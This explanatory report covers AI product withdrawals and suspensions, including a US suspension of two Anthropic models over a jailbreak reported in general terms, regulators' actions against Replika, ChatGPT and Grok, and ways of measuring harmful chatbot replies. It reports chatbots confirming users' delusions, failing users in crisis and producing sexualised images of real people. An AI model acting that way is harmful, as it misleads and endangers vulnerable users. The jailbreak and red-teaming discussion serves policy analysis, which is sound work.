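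Minors' data became the main point of dispute. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that they counted more than 21 million American accounts with sensitive chat histories, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer and says that no accounts of under-18s will pass to the new owner. Minors who already have accounts will therefore lose them under the deal. Keeping new minors out will depend on how well the buyer checks ages. The announcement contains only a general commitment to maintain safety standards.

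The sale may also remove some of the pressure that led to the 2025 restriction. The company asks to sell its assets free of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, in a court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). To that extent, a buyer would get the chatbots without the lawsuits over them. Johnson and colleagues found earlier examples of withdrawn technology reappearing under other owners or names. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another firm, SoundThinking, later acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintained versions of the program.

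### Serious complaints without a prompt withdrawal

Looking only at withdrawals makes complaints seem more effective than they are. Character.AI, for example, continued to offer open-ended chat to minors for a year after Garcia's lawsuit. Its larger competitors also faced serious complaints and modified their products instead of withdrawing them. OpenAI was sued in 2025 over claims that ChatGPT had contributed to a teenager's suicide, and it kept ChatGPT available but changed how it responds to people in distress.

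Meta's first response was similar. Nolan writes that internal documents obtained by Reuters suggested Meta's guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. In October 2025, the month Character.AI announced its restriction, Meta was preparing controls that would let parents block its AI characters or see summaries of the topics their children discussed with them. Children would keep access unless a parent blocked the characters.

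A year later Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for families, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Common Sense Media's testers found that the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, including in conversations about suicide, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's account, written at the end of November 2026, mentions no withdrawal in response. As with Kumma, an outside organisation had tested a product for young people and published alarming results.

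Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns, many of them about systems that do not generate text, such as programs for allocating welfare benefits or recognising faces. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of writing and were still using the other 16. Most of the 24 ended because an organisation that developed or used them chose to stop. Ending a system through the courts often took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to secure a settlement.

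Some organisations in the study repaired their systems instead of withdrawing them. Epic, a health software company, had a sepsis-prediction algorithm in use at several hundred American hospitals. After independent investigators exposed its flaws, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different target, and recommended that each hospital train it on its own data. Repair can be the better choice when people depend on a system. It can also keep a product on the market when the complaint is that it shouldn't exist at all, and Johnson and colleagues note that improving accuracy did not address the harms behind such complaints.

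### What explains the difference

The number of known incidents does little to explain when companies withdrew their products. NEDA acted on one user's screenshots, while Character.AI kept its feature through several lawsuits and a series of press investigations. If companies were applying a common numerical threshold, Character.AI would have acted before NEDA.

Severity, at least as outsiders would rank it, doesn't explain how quickly companies act either. Galactica's false science was less serious than a suicide allegedly caused by a chatbot, yet Meta acted in three days. Part of the reason may be that anyone could see Galactica's errors, whereas lawyers can spend years contesting the claim that a chatbot caused a death. Settlements then end the cases without a verdict. A company that waits for proof of causation before withdrawing a product will therefore respond slowest to the gravest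 allegations. A workable threshold would have to allow action on evidence of dangerous behaviour, before anyone has proved an injury.

Press attention is a more plausible explanation for these withdrawals. Johnson and colleagues found that critics were much more likely to get a prompt response when their complaints were highly visible, and that problems settled in private were less likely to end in a fix or a withdrawal. Oregon's human services department had used an algorithm to screen child welfare cases for four years when the Associated Press published a story about it. Two weeks later, after a senator had asked questions, the department decided to stop using it. The email to Character.AI's help centre fits the same pattern, since it described behaviour at least as alarming as Tessa's but was not publicly known. Publicity was not sufficient, however, since Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI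 made national news and the company responded with new safeguards but left open-ended chat available to minors for another year.

Legal exposure is hard to separate from publicity because the two usually rise together. Companies do not need a lawsuit to act, since none features in the accounts of why Microsoft, Meta or NEDA did so. The first lawsuit against Character.AI led to a partial change within a day, and the full restriction came after regulators had begun asking questions. That sequence suggests that regulators' attention made a difference but does not prove it, because by then the company also had more lawsuits, more bad press and a new chief executive.

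Children's use of Character.AI seems to have affected what the company withdrew more than when it acted. Young people were among its keenest users from its earliest days, and the company offered them open-ended chat for years before withdrawing it for users under 18. Three of the five products in the table had no special connection with children, and their makers were the quickest to act.

The best explanation is how much the maker stood to lose by removing the product. Tay was an experiment and Galactica a demo, and neither had customers who relied on it. Johnson and colleagues likewise found that organisations abandoned stand-alone products such as chatbots far more easily than algorithms that other processes depended on. Character.AI, by contrast, had open-ended conversation at the core of its business, and ending it for minors meant giving up a tenth of its users.

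Character.AI's treatment of individual characters supports this explanation. After the Bureau of Investigative Journalism flagged the Epstein chatbot and several others, the company quickly took them down. Removing one character barely affects a platform on which anyone can create another. The company was slower to give up a feature under the same kind of pressure from the press. Tessa is a partial exception, because NEDA withdrew it just before it was due to replace the helpline's staff. But a charity for people with eating disorders would have found it very hard to defend a chatbot that gave them diet advice.

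A company that looks only at its own interests withdraws a product when it expects to lose more by keeping it unchanged, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation, than by withdrawing it. Meta expected to lose almost nothing by withdrawing Galactica, so the withdrawal shows only that it expected some loss from keeping the product unchanged. We can infer almost nothing from this about how much false science Meta would have tolerated in a profitable product.

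K also differs from the harm to users. A transcript sent privately to a help centre barely raises K, while the same transcript posted on Instagram may raise it a great deal, although the user has suffered equally. This is a good reason not to copy a recall threshold from companies' past decisions, which reflect K and W. A safety threshold should depend on the harm itself. It should also account for how withdrawal would affect people who rely on the product, as hospitals relied on Epic's, rather than how it would affect the company.

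### What publicity hides

All of these conclusions rest on cases that became famous, which severely limits them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 products with equally serious faults, journalists write about 100. Companies withdraw 60 of those 100 and quietly withdraw 90 of the other 900. Someone compiling a list from newspapers will find only the 60 withdrawals that followed press coverage, and may conclude that companies act only under public pressure, even though 90 of the 150 withdrawals happened without public pressure.

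Readers cannot tell from the same list how much the coverage mattered. In this example, coverage raised the chance of withdrawal from 10% to 60%. If companies had instead withdrawn 540 of the 900 unreported products, coverage would have made no difference, but the list of 60 would be the same. Telling the two situations apart requires information about the unreported products, which companies rarely publish.

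Johnson and colleagues studied failed campaigns as well as successful ones, which makes their sample more useful than a list of withdrawals. But their figure of 24 out of 40 can't be used as a general success rate, because they chose cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct what had happened and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes. They also counted a system as abandoned if a single user had dropped it, so PredPol counts as abandoned although other police departments kept it. They warn that their account may not fit recent generative systems.

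Companies' motives are also hard to determine. Few of the organisations in the study publicly explained why they had abandoned a system, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure or financial forecasts sometimes contributed. Character.AI was bankrupt within a year of restricting teenagers' chats. Outsiders cannot tell whether financial concerns already influenced that decision, or in which direction, since losing two million users hurts a struggling company but another round of lawsuits might hurt it more.

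Famous cases are also a poor guide to whether companies withdraw products too readily. A company that suspends a useful feature over a mistaken complaint may attract little notice, and the people who miss the feature have no transcript to post. To judge whether a threshold was too low or too high, outsiders would need a log of the complaints that companies investigated and dismissed, why they dismissed them, and what happened afterwards, which none of the five companies has published.

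## Suspensions ordered by governments

Governments sometimes force a company to suspend an AI product. Italy restricted two chatbots in 2023 on data protection grounds. In January 2026, several Asian countries blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, because people were using it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all users worldwide. None of these governments had published a level of harm at which it would act. They differed in how well they explained their orders and in whether they told the company what it had to do to restore its product.

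### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes that model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safety classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

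At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, whether in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that evening, referred to "recalling" a commercial model, but "suspension" is the better word because both the company and the government said they wanted the models back in use.

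Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and confidentially. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

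### One report of a jailbreak

The order followed a warning from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him.

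At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model.

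Outsiders know Amazon's report only from general descriptions. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The model found a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5.

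Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report warranted, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Her opinion is valuable because few outsiders had seen the report, but Anthropic chose her as a reader and she soon signed an open letter opposing the order.

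Nobody has publicly shown that the technique harmed anyone. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it, but Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. The public basis for suspending the models was therefore a single reported technique, and officials gave no incident count, incident rate or severity rating.

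### The government's case

Officials judged Fable 5 by the abilities that its safeguards restricted. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the administration's "AI czar", argued that the jailbreak gave access to the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be considered minor. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to do the same small tasks was no defence, because jailbreaking GPT-5.5 would unlock less dangerous abilities.

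An administration official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government before release. This statement is the closest thing to a threshold in this case, but the official made it after the order and gave no test or score for deciding whether a model had reached that level.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another source told Axios that none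 of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

Anthropic's account of the day is different. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The company also says it had explicit government approval to release Fable 5. By both accounts, Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor and argued against removing the model, but the accounts differ on whether it had a real chance to fix the problem first.

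The government's trust in Anthropic was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, after which Anthropic added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out and the government received Amazon's report.

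Some critics suspected that the June order was motivated by an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right about the company, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

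Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that when a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The criticism is partly fair. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release as too dangerous, so it could hardly expect officials to treat a gap in Fable 5's safeguards as routine. But its warnings were about the model without safeguards, and nothing made public about the Amazon test shows that the researchers reached the abilities it had warned about.

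The government says it did not rely on Amazon's word alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it was based on an evaluation of the risks and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for such assessments. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests. Neither Kessler nor the official described the results or said whether testing had finished before the letter was sent, roughly a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

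### Whether a narrow jailbreak was reason enough

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the order implied. The company wrote that if governments applied it across the industry, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also considers such a standard unattainable. If a skilled tester can find some narrow jailbreak in every model, finding one is almost no evidence that a model is unusually dangerous. A rule that suspended models on that evidence alone would suspend the safer ones too.

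However, the government had not proposed to apply the standard to every model. The official's remark about the Mythos bar implied that weaker models could stay on the market, and that the halt Anthropic predicted would reach other companies only as their models caught up. That point was near, as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Anthropic's prediction was therefore too broad as a claim about all new models, but much more plausible for the most capable ones.

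The two sides also disagreed about what a narrow jailbreak is evidence of. Anthropic reasoned that the technique gave an attacker nothing new, since other models could produce the same output. The government treated it as a sign that someone might reach the model's more dangerous abilities. The size of that risk depends on how far the technique can be extended. As a hypothetical example, if the monthly chance of an attacker reaching those abilities had been 1%, a worldwide suspension would be hard to justify if Amazon's discovery raised it to 1.1%, but would look prudent if the discovery raised it to 10%. Testers could roughly estimate the real figures by trying variants of the technique on increasingly dangerous tasks.

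Anthropic has some evidence for the lower figure. It says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside companies and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. This account comes from the company with the most to lose, but the government has published no competing estimate.

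A government would also have to weigh any such estimate against the harm a suspension causes. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same issue, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. Anthropic left its older models running, so customers could use those instead.

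Few critics argued that governments should never suspend a model. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Days before the order, Amodei had called for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein contrasts this with what Anthropic received, "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

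The order's legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had said in three published opinions that using software over the cloud is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to set aside the order. Rozenshtein found the government's authority at least plausible. Even if a court upholds the order, export-control law has no scale for how badly a safeguard has failed, since it deals with who receives a technology.

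On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the missing standard. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, including what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had tested other models in the same way, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and what criteria would determine when the public could use the model again. With a published recall rule, most of the answers would have been known before the order.

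### The terms of return

Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend, and talks continued for more than two weeks. Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and let Anthropic's foreign employees back in. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could control its risk by choosing who used it. Fable 5 was meant for anyone, so its safety depended on its safeguards.

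For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the software notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce them but did not publish how common they are, so outsiders cannot judge how much less useful they make the model.

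The 99% figure is impressive, but it covers only one known technique and doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. It is also a rate per attempt. If 1% of attempts succeeded independently, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts are easier for Anthropic to detect through monitoring. Anthropic also says that in the few remaining cases, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

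Government testers helped decide whether this was sufficient. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements may be true, since safeguards can be very strong by industry standards and still fall short of what an agency wants. But if the old safeguards were already that strong, the public needs to know what the new ones added. The government did not publish a threshold for passing, and Fox Business could not determine which changes or assurances had led officials to lift the controls (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

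Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reports:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

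For its part, Anthropic said it will give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and supply staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because governments "have no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

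Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the letter, notes that the letter sets no criteria for reinstating them and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic knows what it agreed to, but other developers cannot tell from the episode what would get a model suspended or how to get the suspension lifted.

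### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to have a lawful reason for using people's personal data. The Garante cited press reports and tests of the app. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but it did not verify their age or block users who said they were children. Some of its replies were unsuitable for children. The Garante reasoned that Luka could not rely on a contract as its lawful reason for using children's data, because children cannot enter into a valid one.

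On 30 March the Garante issued a similar order against OpenAI. It objected that the company had not properly informed people whose data it collected, had no adequate legal basis for using that data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also cited inaccurate information about people in ChatGPT's answers and a recent data breach. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

Neither order depended on how many users had been injured. The legal duties already existed, and the Garante could find a breach without counting harmful conversations. A breach of an existing duty is a clearer trigger than the Commerce Department's, but it is not a full threshold, because the GDPR does not specify how serious a breach must be before a regulator stops a service immediately instead of investigating while it continues. The Garante did at least state its evidence and legal grounds publicly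 when it acted.

The Garante was also more open about how a suspension could be lifted. The Replika order gave Luka 20 days to report what it had done to comply. For ChatGPT, the Garante published a list of conditions on 11 April, less than two weeks after the order. OpenAI had to explain its data use, change the legal basis it claimed for training, let people object to the use of their data or have errors corrected or erased, and ask users to confirm their age. Most of this was due by 30 April, with a stronger system of age checks to follow later in the year. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. The conditions were not in the original order, but OpenAI and its competitors could read them before OpenAI had to meet them.

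### The blocks on Grok

Grok is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to make them appear undressed or in revealing clothes. The results were often public, which made them much easier to count than failures in private conversations.

Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had produced came out in the second half of January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced in 11 days. It estimated that roughly 3 million (about 65%) were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days (about 41%) were sexualised images of women. The campaign group's share is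 higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, before these estimates were published, so the estimates did not trigger the first blocks. The Philippines followed within days. The governments acted on visible examples and the kind of harm involved, without a published count or a stated threshold. This is easy to defend for sexual images of children, because no sensible regulator would wait for a certain number of them before acting.

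Malaysia's regulator gave X and xAI more warning than the US government gave Anthropic. It sent them notices on 3 and 8 January, and concluded that their replies relied too heavily on user reports of abuse. It then restricted access until the companies put effective safeguards in place. This was a stated condition for restoring access, though the word "effective" left plenty of room for judgement.

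xAI tightened Grok in steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but left the capability in place. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well, and would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after the companies had added safeguards. Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that X keep to the measures it had promised, and warned that it could block Grok again.

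All three countries had blocked the whole chatbot over what was mainly a fault in one feature, so people who used Grok only for text lost it too. A regulator usually cannot switch off a single feature on a foreign company's computers, so it often has to choose between blocking the whole product and persuading the company to make the narrower change.

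## How harmful behaviour in a deployed model is counted

Grok's images were public, but most chatbot failures happen in private conversations that only the company can search. Users, clinicians, lawyers and outside testers each find some of these failures, but none sees enough conversations to work out an incident rate. A company that searches its users' conversations sees far more, but still has trouble counting the failures because they are so rare.

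### Distress, bad replies and harm

People easily confuse the number of users in distress with the number who get bad replies or the number harmed by those replies. A suicidal user may get an excellent answer, and a user who gets a terrible answer may ignore it. The number harmed matters most for a recall, but it is the hardest to count.

For users who are already in distress, a simple multiplication links these quantities:

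harmed users = all users × share in distress × share of those who get a bad reply × share of those whom the reply harms

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot in a given week and 0.15% of them, or 1.5 million, show signs of planning suicide. If 5% of those people get a bad reply and the reply harms 1% of the people who get one, the chatbot harms 750 people that week. If the company then cuts bad replies from 5% to 1%, the chatbot harms 150 people, although just as many users are in distress. That number could even rise if the chatbot became better at helping people in distress and more of them used it. Both bad-reply rates and the harm rate are invented.

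The formula leaves out people who were well until a chatbot flattered them into a delusion. Their distress comes after the bad replies, so a count that starts with distressed users will miss the early part of the conversation, when a better reply might have helped most.

### What each source misses

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Failures that users notice and dislike | Flattery that users enjoy, and people too unwell to complain |
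| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Dissatisfaction among very large numbers of users | Harm that appears later or that the user never recognises |
| Automated scans of real conversations | How often a defined pattern occurs | Subtle cases, and whatever happens after the chat |
| Simulated users | How different models handle the same situation | How common the situation is, and whether anyone gets hurt |
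| Clinical case reports | How one person's illness and chatbot use developed | Patients whose clinicians never ask about chatbots, and people who see no clinician |
| Lawsuits | Long transcripts and internal company documents | Cases without a willing plaintiff, and evidence that stays sealed after a settlement |
| Public incident databases | Patterns among publicised cases | Unpublicised cases, and the number of people who used the product safely |

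User ratings can be a misleading measure of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over important personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for example by sending an ex-partner a message that Claude had written. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore reveal harm that users regret, but they can miss cases where the user still holds the false belief.

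Case reports, lawsuits and incident databases are better for finding out how a failure happens than how often it happens. They supply details that testers can turn into a repeatable experiment. But their totals depend partly on publicity, so a database built largely from news stories can grow even if chatbots are getting safer.

The research literature has not filled this gap. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog post on the evidence about mental health chatbots, describes an August review of 119 papers. The reviewers catalogued 22 types of harm but concluded that it remains unclear how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

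### How many users are in distress

The best-known prevalence figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI scanned ChatGPT traffic for three kinds of problem.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
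| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. By September 2026 the weekly total had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, the first group would have grown to at least 700,000 people and each of the others to at least 1.5 million.

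These are estimates of distress, and ChatGPT may have caused none, some or much of it. They are also weekly figures, which can't be converted into yearly ones without knowing whether the same people reappear. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could range from 0.15%, if they were always the same people, to 7.8%, if they were different people every week.

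OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable. This makes the shares hard to use as a warning sign, because a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% could mean either that more users are unwell or that OpenAI has broadened its definition of mania.

### How often the model replies badly

OpenAI was less informative about ChatGPT's replies. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its policies in difficult conversations about mental health, 65% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% fewer in those about emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates before or after the update, so readers can't calculate how many distressed users still got such a reply.

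In test results that OpenAI published, automated graders judged 92% of the new model's replies acceptable on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. The comparison probably overstates the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and choosing questions that a model fails lowers that model's score. OpenAI also says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

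Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement, with the new model giving 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies. If two clinicians disagree about a quarter of replies, their estimates of the rate of undesirable replies can differ by up to 25 percentage points. An incident rate therefore needs a written definition of an undesirable reply, preferably with examples.

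Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring distress, bad replies and harm in the same conversations. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

- About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis.
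- In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, Claude created a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, by confirming a delusion or making up information.
- In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one.
- In 0.018%, there were signs that the user had taken an action that did not reflect their own values, often with regret afterwards.

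In some of the severe cases, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Other users went on to end relationships, cancel subscriptions or confront supposed conspirators. By the paper's calculation, a rate of 0.076% would produce about 76,000 severe cases a day if there were 100 million daily conversations.

This 0.076% is a share of Claude conversations and measures what the model did, whereas OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania is a share of users and measures their condition. The two numbers are close only by coincidence, and a threshold of 0.1% would mean something quite different for each.

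The mix of conversations also affects the overall rate. About 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. If programmers started using Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even though no type of conversation had become safer. Reporting a separate rate for each type of conversation avoids this problem.

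Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people rarely return to a chat to report what happened next. That is plausible, but classifier errors could push the figures in either direction. The first screening lost just over 10% of the conversations it should have kept. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated a moderate case as severe would still be within one level, and the 0.076% figure depends on distinguishing the two.

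### Why scans struggle with rare events

When serious failures are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations contain a serious failure, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It will flag 90 real failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations contain a failure, so counting every flag as a failure would overestimate the failure rate about elevenfold.

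There is a standard correction. If f is the share of conversations flagged, s the share of real failures caught and a the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged, the true rate is:

(f − a) / (s − a)

In the example, f is 0.109%, s is 90% and a is 0.1%, so the formula gives the correct rate of 0.01%. But if the company believes that a is 0.11%, the formula gives a rate slightly below zero. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-alarm rate is therefore enough to hide the harmful behaviour entirely. OpenAI likewise said that small differences in measurement can greatly change its own estimates when the events are this rare.

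It is better to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. A few hundred would be enough to show that roughly 8% were real failures. Finding the failures that the classifier missed is much harder, because only about one in 100,000 unflagged conversations contains one. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had let through content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

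Human review is also slow, and it exposes private conversations to strangers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. A company can reduce the load by reviewing a sample if it only wants to estimate how often harmful behaviour occurs, but a sample may miss the conversation of a particular person in danger.

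### Tests with simulated users

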